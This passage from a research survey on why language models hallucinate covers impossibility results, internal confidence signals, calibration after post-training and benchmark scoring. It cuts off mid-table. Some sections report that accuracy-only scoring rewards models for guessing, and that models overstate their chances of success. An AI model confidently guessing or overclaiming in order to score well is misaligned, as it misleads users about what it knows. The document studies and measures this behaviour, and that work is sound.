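This can take an absurd amount of data. With 27 characters (26 letters and a space), there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. If users' questions can be any strings up to that length, the guarantee requires more training examples than there are strings. Without further assumptions, no learning method can do much better in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues show that if all possible questions are equally likely and the sample is at most half as large as the set of questions, then for any learning method, there is some assignment of correct answers to questions that makes its average error rate at least 50%. They take this as a reason for theorists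 to make stronger assumptions about natural language, not as a forecast of how much data a chatbot needs.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This is a good reply to Xu and colleagues, but it helps little with arbitrary facts, where the missing mass of a realistic sample can be large. Even a small error rate is not always negligible. A service that answers a billion questions a day with an error rate of one in a million would still give a thousand false answers. Suzuki and colleagues point out that information theorists routinely ignore events of very small probability, but they accept that what counts as negligible can depend on the application.

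### Undecidable questions

Some questions have definite answers that no program can compute in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a system always answers "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer can write a program that runs the system on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the system answers, so the system is wrong about this program. The system must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a developer could add a list of corrections and get a system that is always right, which is impossible.

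A problem is undecidable if no program answers every instance of it correctly. A system can still avoid wrong answers by abstaining. For example, when asked whether a program ever stops, it could run the program for a million steps, answer "stops" if it has stopped by then, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never be wrong, but it would abstain on every program that runs for more than a million steps.

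Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions such a system can answer. The note uses computable inseparability, a classical idea from computability theory. If two sets A and B have no members in common, a set separates them when it contains all of A and none of B. A and B are computably inseparable if no program can decide membership in any set that separates them.

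If a system answers "yes" to every question in A and "no" to every question in B, the questions it answers "yes" to form a set that separates A from B. This is true whatever the system does with questions outside A and B, even if it abstains on them. So if A and B are computably inseparable, no computable system that always responds can answer all the questions in both sets correctly.

To see why such sets exist, let A be the programs that print "yes" and stop, and B those that print "no" and stop. Given any system that always responds, a programmer can write a program P that runs the system on the question "What will P print?" If the system answers "yes", P prints "no". If the system answers "no" or abstains, P prints "yes". P stops in every case, so the question has a definite answer, and the system has either answered wrongly or abstained.

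Anyone can find out what P prints by running it. The difficulty comes from programs that never stop, because a system that always responds has to give up on them at some point. Unless it guesses, it will also give up on some programs that would have finished, whatever rule it uses. Imamura notes that a procedure allowed to run forever could answer every question in A and B correctly, but there are harder pairs of sets for which even such a procedure fails.

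Imamura gives an example from mathematics. In a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, the statements that can be proved and the statements that can be refuted are computably inseparable, so no system that always responds can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. A model can, however, truthfully answer a question that a theory leaves open by saying that it is open. Suzuki and colleagues mention one such question, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute.

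Imamura describes the result as a worst-case theorem that doesn't estimate how often systems hallucinate. Like the diagonal argument, it is weaker when questions are weighted by how often they occur. For any fixed source of questions about programs, a developer can make the share of questions in A and B on which the system abstains as small as desired by raising the step limit, and the system still never errs. The waiting time might be enormous, but the theorem only rules out answering every question in A and B correctly.

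### Questions that are expensive to answer

Many hard questions are decidable but take too long to answer. Proofs that a problem is hard often depend on an unproved assumption, so a claim that models must fail on it is only as strong as that assumption:

| Task | Difficulty | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether one statement of first-order logic implies another | Undecidable | None |
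| Deciding statements about whole numbers that use only addition and order (Presburger arithmetic) | Decidable, but time grows at least as fast as 2^(2^(cn)) for some c > 0 | None |
| Listing all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet | The answer has 2ⁿ entries | None |
| Deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target (Subset Sum) | Decidable, with no known fast method | P ≠ NP |
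| Decrypting a message without the key | Decidable by trying every key | The code is secure |

The first four rows come from Xu and colleagues' list of problems on which they expect models to hallucinate. The last is Kalai and colleagues' example of how a calibrated model can err because of computational difficulty. Presburger arithmetic illustrates the difference between undecidable problems and those that take too long to solve. Imamura cites it as a theory in which an algorithm can in principle answer every question, and Xu and colleagues list it because that algorithm takes far too long on some inputs.

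P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes it is true, but notes that programs could still work well on the problems people care about. If it is true, every efficient method for Subset Sum fails on some inputs, though those inputs might be rare.

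The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a stronger conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n true-or-false variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. None of the results in the table depends on ETH. Arguments that language models must fail at a task because ETH implies the task is hard have lost their support, although their conclusions may still be true. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm does not improve on the best algorithms for Subset Sum, which still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

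The refutation also doesn't make hard logic problems easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A model doesn't have to state a falsehood even when a problem is provably hard. For Subset Sum, a system can add up any candidate set of numbers before presenting it. If no candidate passes the check, it can report that it found no solution. It can also decline to list all 2⁵⁰ strings of length 50 over a two-letter alphabet. A model hallucinates on such tasks only if it answers without doing the computation.

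### Limits specific to language models

The diagonal argument and the inseparability theorem apply to every algorithm, including hand-written programs that use no training data. They also hold however much data a learner receives, so they can't show that neural networks or finite samples cause hallucination.

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that a language model will unavoidably hallucinate on any task that needs more computation than the model performs. A model does a fixed amount of computation on a prompt of a given length, whatever the prompt asks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, always performs about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt. The paper estimates the amount at about N² · d operations for N tokens, each represented by d numbers. It bases its argument on the time-hierarchy theorem, according to which some problems can be solved with more time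 but not with less. The theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP or the exponential time hypothesis.

But the theorem doesn't identify those problems, and Sikka and Sikka often treat the time a simple method takes as the time the problem requires. They include the question of how many strings of k tokens can be formed from n tokens, because listing the strings takes exponential time. But the answer is just nᵏ, which is 1,024 for two tokens and length 10. They also note that, without shortcuts, checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. The best known algorithms take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, ignoring smaller factors, which is about a million for 20 cities.

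Their estimate also covers only the computation for a single output token. A model that writes thousands of tokens before answering does thousands of times as much computation. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because each step has the same limited power and the number of steps is too small for many tasks. Their point about the number of steps is reasonable, since no fixed number is enough for every task, but the limited power of each step is a weak objection, because ordinary computers also do long calculations in very simple steps. A model that runs out of steps can still reply that it couldn't finish.

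*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) makes a more precise argument. A Transformer can process a prompt of length N using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of N. Some tasks that chain many small steps together appear to need more memory, such as working out the output of an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications in which each result can feed into later ones. If certain widely accepted conjectures in complexity theory are true, a Transformer can't perform these tasks reliably on long enough prompts. This limit does concern the architecture, but it applies to a model that has to answer straight away. When a model writes out its intermediate steps, as DeepSeek-R1 did to count letters, that text serves as additional memory.

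## Do trained language models carry a usable signal of what they know?

None of these theorems rules out a model that abstains on the questions it would get wrong. To do that, a model needs some measurable quantity that differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training produces such a quantity.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an influential early study from Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions from a 52-billion-parameter base model. They then trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

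On trivia questions that they had kept out of the training set, P(IK) was well calibrated. Its AUROC for separating questions the model usually got right from the rest was 0.864, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On most new kinds of task it did worse, though not on arithmetic:

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
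| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The word problems were new to both versions, so more varied training helped with an unfamiliar task too. Calibration was also worse on new tasks. For example, the version trained only on trivia gave consistently low scores to story passages.

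A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on two models with similar ability but different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so at least part of the signal was specific to the model. P(IK) also rose when they added relevant source material to the prompt, as it should.

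### Probabilities, agreement and probes

Fine-tuning a whole model to predict its own success takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for signals that the model already produces. The one that takes the least compute is the probability that the model gives to its own answer, but this is also low when the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

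Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove the effect of wording in three steps:

1. They sample ten answers to the same question.
2. They use another language model to check which answers imply each other, and group those together.
3. They add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

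SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x), summed over the meanings c

The three versions of "Paris" form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups. If each counts equally, the entropy is ln 3 (about 1.1), the maximum for three answers.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers train the probe on questions for which they already know whether the model answers correctly. The trained probe needs only one pass through the model and can produce a score before the model writes anything.

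Farquhar and colleagues compared these signals on five sets of questions and six open-weight models. The average AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones were:

| Signal | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final activations | 0.687 |

The probe did even worse when trained on one set of questions and tested on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

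Like other agreement scores, however, it can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions. It can also group answers incorrectly. When one model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question.

### Recognising familiar names

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

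Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into a few components drawn from a large set. Many of the components in that set correspond to recognisable concepts. Across all four types of entity, one component was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-name component responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

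Strengthening the unknown-name component in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing the component made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name component led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in larger models. These components came from the base model, so post-training seems to have linked an existing signal to refusal.

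*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to decline to answer, but familiar names switch off this tendency. The mechanism can fail when, for example, a scientist's work appears often in the training data but their birthday never does. If a user asks for the birthday, the familiar name switches off the tendency to decline, and the model produces a date with no basis in its training data.

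The evidence for this comes from case studies. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also analyses a simplified replacement for the model, so they have to confirm its predictions by intervening in the original model.

A model's familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether it has learned a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a component that separated a chat model's right answers from its wrong ones, leaving out questions it declined to answer. The best component had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

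### The commit-abstain circuit

A model can carry a signal that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or lacked a document needed to work it out.

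Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compare the best-scoring token that would begin an answer with the best-scoring token that would begin a phrase such as "Don't know":

Δ = highest answering score − highest abstaining score

If Δ is positive, the model's top answering token is more probable than its top abstaining token. For one unanswerable question Δ was 3.25, which makes the answering token about 26 times as probable. The sign of Δ matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 11 to 41% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

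To find the parts of the network responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the components that make up a transformer. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates towards open and, in a separate run, towards closed. Most gates moved as pushed, but a median of 5.2% did not, and the components attached to those gates form the circuit. A component promotes answering if its gate stayed open when pushed towards closed, and abstaining if its gate stayed closed when pushed towards open.

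Components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network. By the time the ones that promote abstaining take effect, the lean towards answering is often too strong for them to reverse.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by amplifying each group up to threefold:

| Amplified components | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
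| Those that promote answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Those that promote abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

In both cases, one error rate fell by about as much as the other rose. Amplification at this strength therefore works much like moving a threshold, without making the model better at telling the questions apart. At tenfold strength, the components that promote answering nearly eliminated needless abstention. But even at thousandfold strength, the components that promote abstaining did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

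The labels are only approximate, though, since switching off the components labelled as promoting answering made the models answer more questions. It also lowered the AUROC of Δ by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random components outside the circuit. These components evidently carry much of the information about which questions are answerable.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide when to abstain, based on what each component of the circuit contributes to Δ. It decided correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. But much of the same information is available elsewhere in the model. Averaged over the ten models, the small network's AUROC was 0.86. An existing probe that reads whole activations reached 0.84, and a similar network trained on random components from outside the circuit reached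 0.76.

The paper describes hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That description fits the questions it tested, where the problem lies in the question or the supplied text. It did not test wrong answers to answerable questions, such as one about a birthday the model never learned.

### Correct answers and answerable questions

Semantic entropy did best in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison but was barely better than chance in the commit-abstain tests, with an average AUROC of 0.53. This is probably because the comparison measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, while the commit-abstain tests measured how well it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

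Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured both on the same questions. The study used five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and up to 300 questions per model from SelfAware, a dataset that includes philosophical questions with no determinate answer. For each model, Wagner trained simple classifiers on either the probabilities of the model's output or its activations. Their AUROCs were:

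| Input to the classifier | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The average scores for Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale, show why a single threshold on either score has trouble:

| Type of question | Confidence score | Answerability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
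| Answerable, model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Unanswerable questions get slightly higher confidence than wrong answers. A confidence threshold strict enough to reject nearly all unanswerable questions also rejects many right answers. An answerability threshold rejects the unanswerable questions but accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

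Wagner therefore sets a threshold on each score, aiming to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions the model would get wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds kept 12 of the 16 right answers in the test set, while a single threshold on confidence kept 5. These counts are small, and the two-threshold system met both targets with a statistical guarantee for only two of the five models. A single threshold on a learned combination of both signals kept 13 of the 16, so one threshold can work if it doesn't rely on the usual confidence score alone.

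The near-perfect results for activations are also misleading. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87 without using a language model.

Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. The classifier given only the words now reached 0.59, and output probabilities gave 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the question's premise was sound gave at most 0.67. Classifiers trained on activations did better, but reached only 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler method that compares average activations reached 0.74 to 0.78.

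Even a signal this weak can improve a model's behaviour. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one, but also to 57% of sound questions. In another run, the model received the instruction only when a probe had flagged the question, and it objected to 42% of the flawed questions and 14% of the sound ones. With equal numbers of flawed and sound questions, the share of objections that were to flawed questions rose from 56% to 75%.

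### Internal signals and expressed doubt

A signal inside a model helps users only if it affects what the model writes. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with 318 million parameters entirely on Classical Chinese. They then measured its perplexity on descriptions of 92 real and 92 invented historical events. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Perplexity averaged 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones. It was 132.8 for mixtures of the two, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination (real) and presenting the art of flying (invented).

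Perplexity varied widely within each group, so the gap between the averages is less useful than it looks. If the values followed bell curves, the reported spreads would imply an AUROC of only about 0.77 for separating real from invented events.

The model used phrases of uncertainty less often when questions were unfamiliar (3.5% of responses) than when they were familiar (8.3%). In classical texts, "this foolish minister does not know" often politely introduces a confident answer, and the model copied this convention. The difference is weak evidence because it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. But Chen and colleagues also tested seven English and Japanese base models, including GPT-2 XL, which put the population of Mars at 6.6 billion. None of the seven expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions than familiar ones.

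This fits the earlier theory, in which a calibrated base model abstains as often as the writers of its training text did. It leaves open whether post-training can connect the internal signal to the output, and the work on familiar names suggests that it can.

Post-trained models can say how confident they are when asked. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could rank the tasks by their chance of success better than chance alone would, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

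In another experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in turn. They earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and could solve about half of the tasks. After a few rounds, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half and making a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious, but it was no better at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to succeed. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, so the main problem was that those estimates were overconfident.

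Working on a task didn't reliably help models predict their success either. In longer programming tasks, only four of ten models predicted success significantly better after submitting their work than after their first step. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on the shorter tasks they had to give their estimates without reasoning first, so current systems may do better.

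A model's stated confidence may also fail to reflect its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested self-reports by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Their self-reports can therefore depend on internal states, but the models usually missed the change. The test was not about factual knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

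### Performance on new topics

How useful a signal is depends on how many questions a model must decline to become accurate. Suppose a model gets half of its questions right, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. For 90% of its answers to be correct, it has to abstain until its answer rate falls to roughly these levels:

| AUROC | Answer rate |
| --- | --- |
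| 0.7 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 53% |

With a perfect signal, a system could answer 56% of questions. A signal with an AUROC of 0.7 is clearly better than chance but nearly useless for deciding which questions to answer, while an AUROC of 0.9 could support a cautious system.

Many signals fall from the upper part of this range to the lower part on new kinds of question. P(IK) fell from 0.864 on trivia to between 0.6 and 0.7 on stories, code and word problems. Wagner's probes fell from at least 0.97 on SelfAware to between 0.65 and 0.70 on CREPE. But probes trained on CREPE itself reached only 0.69 to 0.73, so the transferred probes did almost as well. Most of the drop probably occurred because SelfAware's wording had made the original task easy.

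The small network trained on the commit-abstain circuit transferred better. Without retraining on SelfAware, it made the right decision about 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the sign of Δ. Semantic entropy needs no training, which makes it easier to use on new topics, but it misses errors that the model makes consistently.

Language models therefore have some ability to separate the questions they can answer from those they can't, but the models in these studies cannot do so reliably, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question. Most of those models are far smaller than the best current ones, and size may help. In Wagner's tests, activations predicted whether an answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64 in the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 in the three largest.

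## Does training after pretraining cure overconfidence or cause it?

Whether a model acts on such a signal depends largely on post-training. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but it has often made models more overconfident.

### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of post-training making a model less calibrated. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the probabilities the base model gave to answer options closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, they matched much less well. The same post-training barely changed GPT-4's exam results and greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. So a model can become less calibrated and, on some questions, more truthful at the same time.

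Later models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Zero is perfect. They also tested whether the chat format was to blame, by giving the post-trained models the questions both as plain text and as a chat message:

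| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained (plain text) | Calibration error, post-trained (chat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
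| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training raised both accuracy and calibration error in every model. The chat format added a little to the error, but most of the error was present without it. In each family, the smaller model was worse calibrated after post-training.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the user supplied it. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure of confidence. Attributing the answers to the user instead of the model improved calibration, but this doesn't show that the models judged the answers any better. The researchers tested the models on all four options in turn, three of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence would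 have improved calibration.

The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the responses raters prefer. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, which penalises miscalibration, while training that maximises a reward has no such penalty.

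Suppose a model gives one date a 60% probability of being someone's birthday and another date 40%, and these probabilities are accurate. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives the first date, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first date. Fifty sampled answers will then all agree, although that date still has a 40% chance of being wrong. The samples no longer show the model's uncertainty, even though it has lost no knowledge.

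The damage can be reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on a set of examples. For open-ended tasks, these examples were the models' own correct solutions. The fine-tuning reduced the average calibration error to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879. Further reinforcement learning left the error at 0.135, and the small improvement came only from the model getting more answers right.

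### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to developers optimising what they measure, which generally doesn't include calibration. Most measure accuracy, scoring a right answer 1 and anything else 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model's beliefs, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

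A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still scores 0, the expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is positive when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering (0.8 − 3 × 0.2), while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50% and 90%. A test can also give partial credit for abstaining instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, a credit of 0.75 for "I don't know" creates the same 75% threshold.

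Few influential tests give credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any. Even there, a grader following the instructions might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, because it doesn't help the user much, and give 5 or 6 to a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Adding a test of calibration would not be enough. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has no calibration error even though it always hallucinates. A model that is always right but reports 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the largest possible calibration error.

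### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The right penalty for an error depends on the situation, since a wrong elevator capacity can do more harm than a wrong acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the model is given the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in advance. To see how open rubrics would affect developers' choices, they tested a simple method for reducing hallucination on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

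Each model answered the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The average scores were:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy: no check | Ordinary accuracy: check | Stated penalty 0: no check | Stated penalty 0: check | Stated penalty 1: no check | Stated penalty 1: check |
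| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered every model's accuracy but also removed many errors. Judging by the scores, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of questions for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

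The result at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers changed the check. Abstaining can't help when errors carry no penalty, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. At a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. For example, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty also lets the model adjust to it. Without any check, telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its score from 0.02 to 0.22.

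The models did not adjust enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. The models were overconfident, failed to apply the rule, or both.

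This experiment shows that a different score would favour a known way of reducing hallucination. Because it involved no training, it doesn't show how much less a model would hallucinate if its developers had optimised it for that score from the start. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary tests are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be.

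### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training can also cause errors through the content of its examples. People or other models write the example responses, which may include facts the model being trained has never learned. The model is then trained to state things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the question in their paper's title, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

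The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

The formula gives accuracy in per cent, where k is the share of fine-tuning examples that are known facts the model has fitted, and u is the share that are unknown facts it has fitted. With an even mixture of known and unknown facts, it gives 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half and 36.4% once it has fitted the rest. In the most extreme case, the model trained only on unknown facts. Early in training, it answered 95.6% of the test questions in the best-known category correctly, but this fell to 55.8% after it had learned all the new facts. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm.

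Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned new facts. When the fine-tuning data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

One study tested three explanations for why a model makes errors about old facts after learning new ones: it might learn a habit of answering regardless of whether it has learned the answer, it might run out of room to store facts, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. The study trained the model on facts about invented places. When the places had realistic names, the model forgot facts about real places, and it forgot more as the number of new facts grew. When the places had random codes for names, it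 forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Neither a lack of room nor a general habit of answering would produce this difference, so interference is the best explanation for these errors.

Interference is also largely preventable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities too far from those of an earlier version. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones dropped only about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. On a realistic set of instructions, the penalty cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

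However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. A learned habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions that the model could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024) that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses it saw for unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. A model that saw confident answers to those examples will therefore answer confidently, and one that saw "I don't know" should learn to abstain.

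Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove facts the model didn't know from real fine-tuning data. They split 3,468 example responses into individual claims, picked out the claims that depended on factual knowledge, and asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five questions about each. If Qwen3 4B couldn't recall a claim consistently, another model rewrote the response without that claim, or replaced the response with a refusal if too little was left. About 79% of these claims remained.

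They then asked the fine-tuned models for short biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia:

| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
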